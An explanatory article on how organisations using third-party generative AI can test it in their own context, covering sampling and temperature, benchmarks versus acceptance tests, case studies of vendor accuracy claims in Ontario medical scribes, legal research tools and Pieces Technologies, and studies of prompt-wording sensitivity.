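# How users of third-party generative AI can test it themselves when its outputs depend on context

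## What is being tested, and by whom

In user-side testing of generative AI, organisations and individuals run their own tests on an AI system that another company built or hosts. These systems are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. The trained models can write answers, summaries, letters or code. Most organisations that use such models pay for access to another company's model instead of training their own, add their own instructions and documents, and provide the resulting system to staff, clients or patients.

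Users test third-party generative AI themselves because its outputs depend on context, meaning everything besides the core question that can affect the output, from the instructions the model received beforehand to the apparent identity of the person asking. Chance also affects the output. A good answer to a question asked once is therefore only weak evidence of how the system will behave next week, for a different person, with a long document attached.

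### From developer to end user

A hypothetical tenants' advice charity gets more questions about eviction notices than its advisers can answer. It pays for access to a language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the charity's leaflets and puts a chat box on its website. The company that trained the model is the developer. The company that sells or hosts it is the vendor, and may also be the developer. The charity is the user, the party that relies on a system it did not build (much of the literature says "deployer"). The tenant who types into the chat box is the end user. Someone who pays for a chatbot and types into it at home is both user and end user.

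| Party | What it can change | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's learned weights | The inside of the model, but not the charity's setting |
| Vendor | Which model version answers, safety filters, serving software, sometimes extra instructions | Its own software and, depending on the contract, the traffic through it |
| User (the charity) | Its own instructions and documents, the settings the vendor exposes, whether to launch at all | What it sends and what comes back |
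| End user (the tenant) | The question, its wording, the facts and papers they supply | The reply |

After the tenant, the charity has the most at stake, but it lacks most of the relevant information. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes vendors that change weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers call, and that rarely expose version identifiers. A customer who notices different behaviour often cannot tell which of these changed, or whether anything changed at all.

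According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build systems on them documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, adds that the model's provider and the system's provider can be different actors, with obligations at both levels. The documentation helps, but it cannot cover how the model will behave with the charity's own leaflets and callers.

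### Model, product and endpoint

"We tested the model" can mean several things, and people who say it often don't notice which one they mean.

The model is the set of learned weights and the computation that runs on them. The product is the model plus the software around it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of a product: an input filter, a system prompt with standing instructions, a knowledge base that supplies documents, the model itself, and an output filter. The endpoint is the address through which customers call a hosted model, together with whatever model and software handle requests sent there. Several endpoints can use the same model with different filters and settings, and the model behind an endpoint can change from month to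 month.

A test result applies to a particular product calling a particular endpoint on a particular date. Any broader conclusion about "the model" is an inference from that result.

A fault in one part of an application can also cause errors in another. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into an outer shell of ordinary software, a layer that assembles the model's input, and a core containing the model and its serving software. In one of the paper's examples, a formatting error in the shell leads the middle layer to build a faulty prompt, and the model then produces a strange answer. Someone reading only the answer would blame the model. IMDA warns that an application can also give the correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, which hides a fault that will surface on some other question. It therefore recommends testing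 the components separately as well as testing the finished output. The charity can inspect its own leaflet search, but it can test the vendor's filters only by examining what comes back.

### How context and chance shape the output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text in front of it. Through a mechanism that engineers call attention, it weighs how relevant each token is to the others, which is how, in an example from Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a nearby "river" settles what "bank" means. The result is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents the whole context at that point. The model compares this vector with a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary and so gives every candidate a score. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

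$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out the probabilities are. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy example of a customer-service system whose context reads "refund order please" and whose vocabulary has only four tokens, each representing an action. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

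| Action | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, given the same question each time, the system looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the rest. At low temperature it nearly always picks the top candidate, and software that offers a setting of zero usually just picks the highest score. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

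In the toy case the context vector is (1.0, 0.5). If an earlier complaint in the conversation had made it (−0.5, 1.5) and the token vectors stayed the same, the four scores would be 0.5, 0.35, 1.25 and 0.5, and "ask to clarify" would be the most likely choice, with a probability of about 0.43 at temperature 1. At temperature zero the system would look up the order every time in the old context and ask for clarification every time in the new one. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't reduce the dependence on context. It removes most of the randomness, though the vendor's hardware and software still cause some variation between identical runs.

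Small differences also grow, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. If a reply to a tenant happens to open with "Yes", the rest will tend to justify that answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the typical context window at around 100,000 tokens, any of which can affect the next one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations only 20 tokens long, so any test can cover only a sample of what the system might produce.

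### The layers of context

For the charity's chat box, the text that reaches the model can include:

- System instructions, which set the role, the tone and the limits. The charity writes some of these. The vendor may add others that the charity never sees.
- The wording and format of the question. "Is a two-week notice valid?" and "landlord says im out in 2 wks can he do that" raise the same legal point.
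- The conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, right or wrong.
- Documents, whether the software retrieves them from the charity's leaflets or the tenant pastes in the notice itself. An out-of-date leaflet can do real damage here. Türkoğlu recounts a small test in which a system working from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia scored 70% on the world leaders of 2016 and 4% on those of 2018.
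- Stored memory, meaning notes that some products keep from earlier sessions and insert into later ones.
- Signals about who is asking: a name, a dialect, a stated job, a remark about children or immigration status.

The tenant, the charity and the vendor each supply part of the context, and the middle layer of software determines what is passed on to the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the input to a given call may contain all or only part of the conversation, and Ma and colleagues list compressing the context among that layer's functions. Two chats that look identical on the tenant's screen may therefore give the model different inputs.

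### Benchmarks and acceptance tests

Most published figures about language models come from benchmarks. IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam. The dataset is the question paper, often with an answer key, the metric is the marking scale, and the evaluator is the marker, which can be a simple program, a person or another language model. The benchmark MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in law, medicine, history and other subjects, and a program can score the answers by counting exact matches with the key. Every system answers the same questions, so anyone can compare the scores.

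An acceptance test checks a system against one buyer's requirements so that the buyer can decide whether to accept it. In *An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing*, a guide from the US National Bureau of Standards, Wallace (1986) advised customers to set measurable criteria, such as a "1 second response" for a named operation instead of "fast response time". Wallace also advised customers to write their own tests, including stressful and unusual cases, because developers may design tests that demonstrate only the features they know to work.

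The line between acceptance tests and benchmarks isn't sharp. Wallace noted that when a buyer is choosing among several similar programs, and so needs repeatable cases, the acceptance test starts to resemble a benchmark. A user can also borrow a public benchmark for part of the job. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, with the caveat that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. No public benchmark can supply the pass mark. IMDA rejects a universal baseline, since a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service, and leaves each organisation to set its own threshold.

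Wallace's 1986 account doesn't fully fit a hosted language model because it mainly concerns custom-built software, which came with written requirements and ran at the customer's site. The charity has no copy of the model, and nobody has specified what it will say about eviction notices. Chishti and colleagues conclude that the customer has to write the specification.

### From CheckList to tests of language-model applications

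*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) connected software testing to language models by introducing CheckList, a method for testing language software from outside, without access to its training data or internals. Testers draw up a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names. The columns are kinds of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes that should not affect the output, and changes that should change it in a known direction. The last two kinds led to what a user of generative AI can write down as an invariance requirement (a stated change of context must not change a stated part of the output) and an expected-change requirement (a stated change of context must change the output in a stated way).

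Ribeiro and colleagues tried their method, CheckList, on the paid services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon that label text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines, which should make no difference, changed Google's label in 20.8% of cases, Amazon's in 14.8% and Microsoft's in 7.0%. All three services mislabeled at least 90% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A research model that scored 92.7% on a standard test set mislabeled 84.8% of these sentences. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The systems tested are long obsolete, and their failure rates are not evidence about current models. The method has lasted because it requires only inputs and outputs, which customers have.

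Its target was easier to test, though, because a sentiment service returns a label and a program can check whether the label changed. A language model returns paragraphs, and two differently worded paragraphs may give a tenant the same advice. Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary software tests still work for the shell of an application, but that checks for an exact match have to be replaced by judgements about meaning.

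Proposals for testing whole applications have multiplied since 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, because most testing had covered the underlying models and little had covered the finished applications. IMDA's guidance grew partly out of that pilot. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, wants teams to write acceptance tests before they write any prompts, and to turn every failure the tests miss into a permanent test. Chishti and colleagues propose much the same approach for vendor updates. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

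These documents agree, but their evidence is thinner than CheckList's. Liang leaves the comparison with less formal ways of working to future research. Chishti and colleagues tried their framework on only 25 prompts, call the exercise exploratory, and say they set their thresholds by intuition. The case for testing in one's own setting rests more on how these systems work than on any trial showing that organisations that test do better.

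### The charity's protocol

The charity's test has seven parts. Its staff need access to the system tenants will use, which may not be the one in the vendor's demonstration. They write requirements for what an answer about an eviction notice must and must not contain. They build test cases, each of which puts one question in one context and has a rule for deciding whether the output passes, so 60 questions in 9 contexts make 540 test cases. They run each test case five times and grade each of the 2,700 outputs against its rule. They use statistics to estimate how much of any difference in pass rates, the shares of outputs that meet their rules, could be due to chance. To monitor the system after launch, they keep the test cases as a test suite and rerun it, since the endpoint may change without notice. Finally, someone, preferably a named person, has to decide whether tenants get the chat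 box at all, and for which questions.

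## Why a vendor's accuracy figures do not settle the matter for a buyer

Suppose the vendor of the charity's chat box advertises that its system answers 95% of housing-law questions correctly (both the charity and the figure are invented). The charity would have little reason to run its own test if its tenants could expect the same accuracy, but that depends on several conditions, any of which can fail on its own.

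### Where the figure and the buyer part ways

The vendor tests the system on different inputs from the user's. An accuracy figure is an average over a mix of questions, so it changes with the mix even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system gets 95% of simple questions right and 40% of complicated ones. It scores 89.5% on a test set where 90% of the questions are simple. People who come to an advice charity have often failed to find an easy answer elsewhere, so perhaps half of their questions are complicated. The same system scores 67.5% on that mix.

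The people in a vendor's test can also differ from those the buyer will use the system on. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives an example that does not involve generative AI, a face-recognition system the province bought to verify identities online. The vendor's 2022 report called its group of 214 test subjects "too small" and not diverse enough. The vendor's 2023 test of defences against faked faces covered only people aged 18–30 and 51–70. The ministry did not do enough to evaluate or close these gaps.

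A vendor may also define an error differently from the buyer. Many vendors report a rate of "hallucinations", a word for false or invented output, but it has no settled definition. Dahn, who runs product management for Thomson Reuters' legal research service, Westlaw, acknowledged in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that people often use the word only for fabrications, which are "just one type of error". In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). A count of invented cases would have found no errors, because the cases cited were real, but the briefs contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

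A vendor's choice of which results to report can also mislead buyers, even if every statement is true. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four products on 200 legal research questions, and Counsel Stack got the highest score on every criterion. Alexi, another of the four, announced that it had tied for the highest score on single-jurisdiction questions and had beaten a group of lawyers on accuracy, 80% to 71%. A buyer who saw only those figures would not learn that Counsel Stack came first.

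Vendors benefit from a high accuracy figure, and grading legal or medical text leaves plenty of room for that interest to influence the result. Someone must rule on borderline answers, decide when the test set is finished, and judge whether a bad run was a technical fault. A person whose sales depend on the result can make each of these decisions in good faith and still produce a figure that is too high. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) cites facial recognition and hiring software, where vendor-led audits missed serious accuracy and fairness problems.

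Finally, the figure applies to only one version of the system. A buyer can't treat it as a minimum for later versions, because newer versions are not always better. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), rates of invented citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

Even a wholly honest vendor would have tested its own inputs, under its own definition of an error, on a version that it will later replace. These differences can make its accuracy figure too low or too high for a given buyer. If the charity's questions are easier than the vendor's, for example, the advertised 95% might be too low. The vendor also has to pick some summary, and an average over all customers can conceal how the AI performs for the one group that a particular buyer serves. Buyers therefore have reason to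 test the AI themselves even if they trust the vendor. Self-interest adds a bias, usually upwards, by tempting vendors to hide bad results or grade generously.

### Medical scribes in Ontario

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, ran a competition to choose scribe vendors for a list from which doctors, therapists and other health professionals could buy, and approved 20. It gave every vendor in the competition the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies compared the resulting notes with the recordings.

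The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the evaluators' comments and found at least one kind of error in the notes from each of the 20 approved systems. Nine systems produced fabrications, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or the statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six did so in both. In the audit's summary graphic, only those six are counted as having incomplete information. The same notes therefore give a failure rate of 30% if a system must miss details in both consultations to fail, or 85% if missing them in one is enough.

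Two consultations are far too few to estimate any system's error rate. Because all the systems got the same two recordings, a single indistinct drug name could also account for many of the 12 wrong drugs. But a test this small can still refute a claim of very high accuracy, though it can't confirm one. A scribe that got the drug wrong in only 1 consultation in 100 would have about a 2% chance of doing so in two consultations, so 20 such scribes would produce 0.4 failures on average. Twelve failures mean either that the systems were much worse than that or that these recordings were unusually hard for them, and a buyer needs to know in either case.

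Supply Ontario had this evidence and gave it almost no weight. The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, and the approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159 points, or 30%. Approval required 371 points, with no minimum on any single criterion, so a bidder that scored zero for accuracy could still be approved by earning 371 of the other 510 points.

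The agency relied on the vendors' own statements for much of the rest. In the first stage, vendors attested that their systems met the requirements, including generating comprehensive notes. Eleven of the 20 supplied no independent security audit or certification, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessments. Vendors described their procedures for addressing bias, such as misheard accents, but did not have to provide test results.

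Even the accuracy test depended partly on trust. Vendors ran the recordings through their systems offline and sent in the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The Auditor General warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, but did not report that any had. Repeated processing could hide errors because generated text varies by chance from run to run. If a system makes a serious error in half of its runs, four attempts will produce at least one note without one 94% of the time, and the vendor could submit that note unedited.

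Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, replying that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. The mandatory stage involved no checking, which weakens that reply. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. Doctors had guidance to review the notes by hand, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

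### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big American legal research companies, sold AI tools in 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the model the documents it finds.

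Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested the vendors' promises with 202 questions. They preregistered the questions, filing them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later keep only those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into a fresh conversation between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or claimed support from a source that didn't provide it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A second grader marked a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85.4% of them.

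| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have nearly the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was kept down by the large share of questions, more than half, that it did not answer completely. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, against about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates, the kind of figure vendors advertise, would have thought the two tools equally good.

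The definition of a hallucination also mattered in single answers. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. That is a hallucination under the researchers' definition. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* restated the promise as "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", which the answer arguably meets, since the link leads to a real document. The article's full headline claimed accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product, but the comparison was with Ask Practical Law AI, the weakest tool in the table.

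Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in its own testing, "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real-world questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. The company also said that the study included types of question that the product rarely or never received.

The same product got 42% from one careful group of graders and about 90% from another, but the two figures measure different things. Of the two groups, only Thomson Reuters knew what its customers typed. Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard questions to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter it in ordinary work. Thomson Reuters' figure is an average over all its customers, under its own grading rules, from data it did not publish. A firm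 that mostly handles unsettled questions in one state can't use either figure to tell how accurate the product would be for its own work.

The figures in the table are now out of date. The researchers noticed answers changing even during the study, especially from Lexis+ AI, and LexisNexis released a second generation soon afterwards. LLRX advises against applying the 2024 rates to the current products. Results from later tests are mixed. Vals AI collected answers in July 2025 and measured accuracies of 78% to 81% for three specialist products and ChatGPT, but its test included no products from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

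Both companies' tools for comparing state laws did poorly in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). On yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, drawn from a benchmark of 1,647 questions, the Westlaw tool was right 58% of the time and the Lexis+ tool 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

That study tested the Lexis+ tool in two modes, one that surveys all the states at once and one that looks at up to three the customer selects. The researchers asked the same 24 questions in both modes, and 12 of the answers changed. Accuracy was 66% in the first mode and 83% in the second. Two law firms with the same subscription could therefore get quite different accuracy, depending on which mode they usually use.

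Independent results need scrutiny too. Afane and colleagues graded the tools against a compilation by US Department of Labor lawyers, but then found gaps in it. A third tool, STARA, seemed to have wrongly reported a legal provision in 181 cases, but in 135 of them the provision existed and the government's lawyers had missed it. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA. The team lacked the resources to recheck the commercial tools' far more numerous apparent errors in the same way, so the 58% and 64% for those tools may be somewhat too low.

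### An error rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which are the same number. At least four large Texas hospitals used its products. Pieces later reached an agreement with the state that describes those products as "meant to be relied on by physicians", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

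In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The settlement imposed no fine and did not establish the true rate. The attorney general's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, so outsiders can't check the allegation any better than the advertised rate. But they can work out how much evidence would be needed to support such a rate.

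Take the most favourable case, in which a company examines $n$ independent summaries and finds no severe error at all. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a spotless result would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the company needs $n$ large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

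For $p = 1/100{,}000$, the test requires about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. One severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000.

Pieces had enough summaries to test for a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000. It had announced more than 5.4 million, and at that rate about 54 of them would contain severe errors. The main constraint is the time needed to check them. If a physician needed five minutes to check a summary against the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

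Pieces automated most of the reading. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random, that a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and that a physician reviews those. This is a sensible way to find and correct errors, but it can undercount them, because an error the second AI misses never reaches the physician. If the AI catches half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured one, and a record with no detected errors would have to cover 600,000 summaries instead of 300,000 to support the same claim. To learn what share the AI catches, physicians would have to read a large sample of the summaries it did not flag. It is not public whether Pieces had them do this.

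Under the agreement, if Pieces uses metrics in its advertising, it must explain what they mean and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate the figures. The duty to explain addresses how the metrics are defined, which is a problem here because, as Pieces pointed out, the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations by severity.

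A hospital could not have verified the advertised rate of severe errors by itself. If its staff had checked 300 summaries and found nothing wrong, they could have said with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%, a thousand times the advertised figure. Measuring a rate as low as the advertised one is a job for vendors or large pooled studies. But a hospital can check 300 of its own summaries to find out whether the software fails often on its wards, with its record system and its patients.

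### Who should do the testing

Vendors generally have more data and more skill in testing than their customers. Thomson Reuters could draw on the questions that lawyers actually ask, and a small charity could not match its panel of graders. For general competence and rare failures, a vendor's evidence will often be the best there is, provided that the vendor publishes its method. But the charity's advisers know more about what matters in its case. They know which mistakes about an eviction notice lead to people losing their homes and how tenants describe their problems, and they have the leaflets that the system will use. Thomson Reuters itself encourages customers to compare the accuracy of its products with that of others, which suggests that its own figure is not enough.

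Cost is the harder objection. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told Lerner, a reporter at Law360 Pulse, that an evaluation like theirs is "incredibly resource-intensive" and that companies ought to provide evidence for their own claims. Magesh and colleagues mention that Paul Weiss, a law firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated one legal AI product internally but published no figures. If only firms of that size can afford to test these products, there is less reason to hope that AI will widen access to justice.

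A small test can find frequent failures. A failure that affects 5% of the charity's questions will turn up at least once among 60 independent questions with a probability of about 95%. In Ontario, two recordings were enough to expose wrong drugs. The charity's full plan takes more work. At two minutes per output, grading 2,700 outputs by hand would take 90 hours, which a very small organisation may not have. It can test fewer contexts, or have an adviser check every answer before it goes out, though that also takes time. If it can do neither, it has no good basis for offering the system to tenants, even with a vendor's accuracy figure.

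Some duplicated testing is wasteful. A thousand clinics do not each need to find out that a scribe confuses two common drugs. A central body like Supply Ontario could have tested for this once for the whole province, with more recordings and a minimum score for accuracy. Tenants' charities under the same housing law could likewise share questions and model answers, though they would have to keep some questions private. Developers may train on published test questions, and vendors may fix the specific failures a test exposes without fixing the underlying weakness, which is why Magesh and colleagues withheld a random half of their data. Most of the remaining testing is not duplication, because each user's instructions, documents and end users differ.

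The record in law suggests some obstacles to having independent evaluators do all the testing once for every buyer. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part in its legal research test and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the tested companies are its customers. Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford team access to AI-Assisted Research three times. It granted access after the team released the first version of the study, which covered only Ask Practical Law AI, as LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports.

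Better rules on access could fix much of that, but test results would still go out of date. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast, and that each study covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. The studies also simplify how people use these tools. Vals AI sent its questions as single prompts with no follow-up, and often included a hint about which jurisdiction's law to search. A tenant who doesn't know which rules apply can't provide that hint.

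Shared testing can therefore replace much of what users would otherwise do alone. It can rule out weak products, compare the rest on common tasks, check security, correct the answer key, and provide the very large samples needed to study rare errors. It can cover the charity's own instructions and leaflets only if somebody tests the charity's own application, as the specialist firms in Singapore's pilot did for the organisations they worked with. The charity would still have to decide how many wrong answers about eviction are too many.

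The charity can use the vendor's 95% to put the product on its shortlist. Before going further, it asks the vendor which questions it used, what counted as an error, which version was tested, and how many answers a person read. Good replies would let the charity focus its 60 questions on situations the vendor's test left out.

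## How much outputs change with context

The charity's plan to ask 60 questions in 9 contexts makes sense only if context changes answers often enough to matter. Published measurements of the effect of context range from almost nothing to 76 percentage points. Much of that range comes from what the researchers changed, how they scored the answers, and whether they looked at averages or single questions. Many of the largest effects were measured on models that are now several years old.

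### Early results on wording and format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. A program varied the capital letters, spacing, separators and option numbering but left the words alone. The researchers ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread for each, meaning the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst format:

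$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Here $m(p_i)$ is the accuracy with format $p_i$. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. On one task, a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 had a spread of 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A spread can only grow as testers try more formats, so 76 and 56 points are the largest spreads the searches found. A typical change of format had a much smaller effect.

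In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead. They collected about 5,000 paraphrases for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. One model ranked first on a task with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. No wording was consistently better across models, and Sclar and colleagues had found the same for formats.

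These figures come from models that are all long out of date, and most of the models were small. The scoring was also crude. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on most tasks, and Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability.

### Whether the scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid automated scoring. Some scoring programs compare the probabilities of the listed options without checking the model's written reply. Others search for particular words and can miss a correct answer worded differently. A new prompt template may change how a model expresses its answer without changing the answer, and a rigid program will then record a loss of accuracy.

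In one study, researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where they could, they scored the results both by the usual rules and with a judge model, a language model that decides whether a reply means the same as the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% under the usual rules, depending on the template. Guessing among four options would score about 25%. The standard deviation across templates, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the usual rules and 0.005 with the judge model. The judge model also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

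Better rules produced rankings about as stable as a judge model's on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers used a program that recognises different ways of writing the same expression. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses the same problem in probability scoring by giving each option the score of its highest-scoring paraphrase.

Rigid scoring therefore probably explains a good part of the early results, and a user who grades by exact match will see instability that isn't there. Judge models make errors too, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how rewording a judge's own prompt affects its grading. The templates in Hua and colleagues' test changed only the instructions around each question, whereas two tenants with the same problem will word the question itself differently.

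### Stable averages can hide changed answers

Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For only 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers take these figures as evidence that templates matter little, but someone who has to rely on single answers could reasonably conclude that they matter a lot.

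Both readings are partly right, because 12 templates give the answer to each question many chances to change. If each template independently produced an odd result on only 2.6% of questions, about 27% of questions ($1 - 0.974^{12}$) would have at least one odd result. A tenant who asks once would rarely be affected, but a charity that hears its common questions in dozens of wordings would give some tenants the wrong answer on many of those questions.

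Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the human check, which used GPT-4.1-mini, agreement was highest, at 88%, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In a test reported in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the same model got only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right.

An average stays the same when gains and losses cancel. If 54 of the charity's 60 questions pass in one wording and 54 in another, the same six questions may have failed both times, or twelve different ones may have failed once each. Only a question-by-question comparison shows which happened.

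Faghih and colleagues made that comparison for 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with free-form answers. A language model reworded the questions, and two automatic checks removed versions whose meaning had changed. The researchers turned off random sampling, so that as little variation as possible would come from chance. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. Single questions were much less stable, as the results for GPT-4.1 illustrate:

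| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result across wordings | Questions where those two results differ | Questions with mixed results across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 5% | 8% |

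On SimpleQA the two accuracies were almost identical, but the result changed on one question in seven. The most extreme case was a very small model, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA stayed the same, but the result changed on 23% of the questions.

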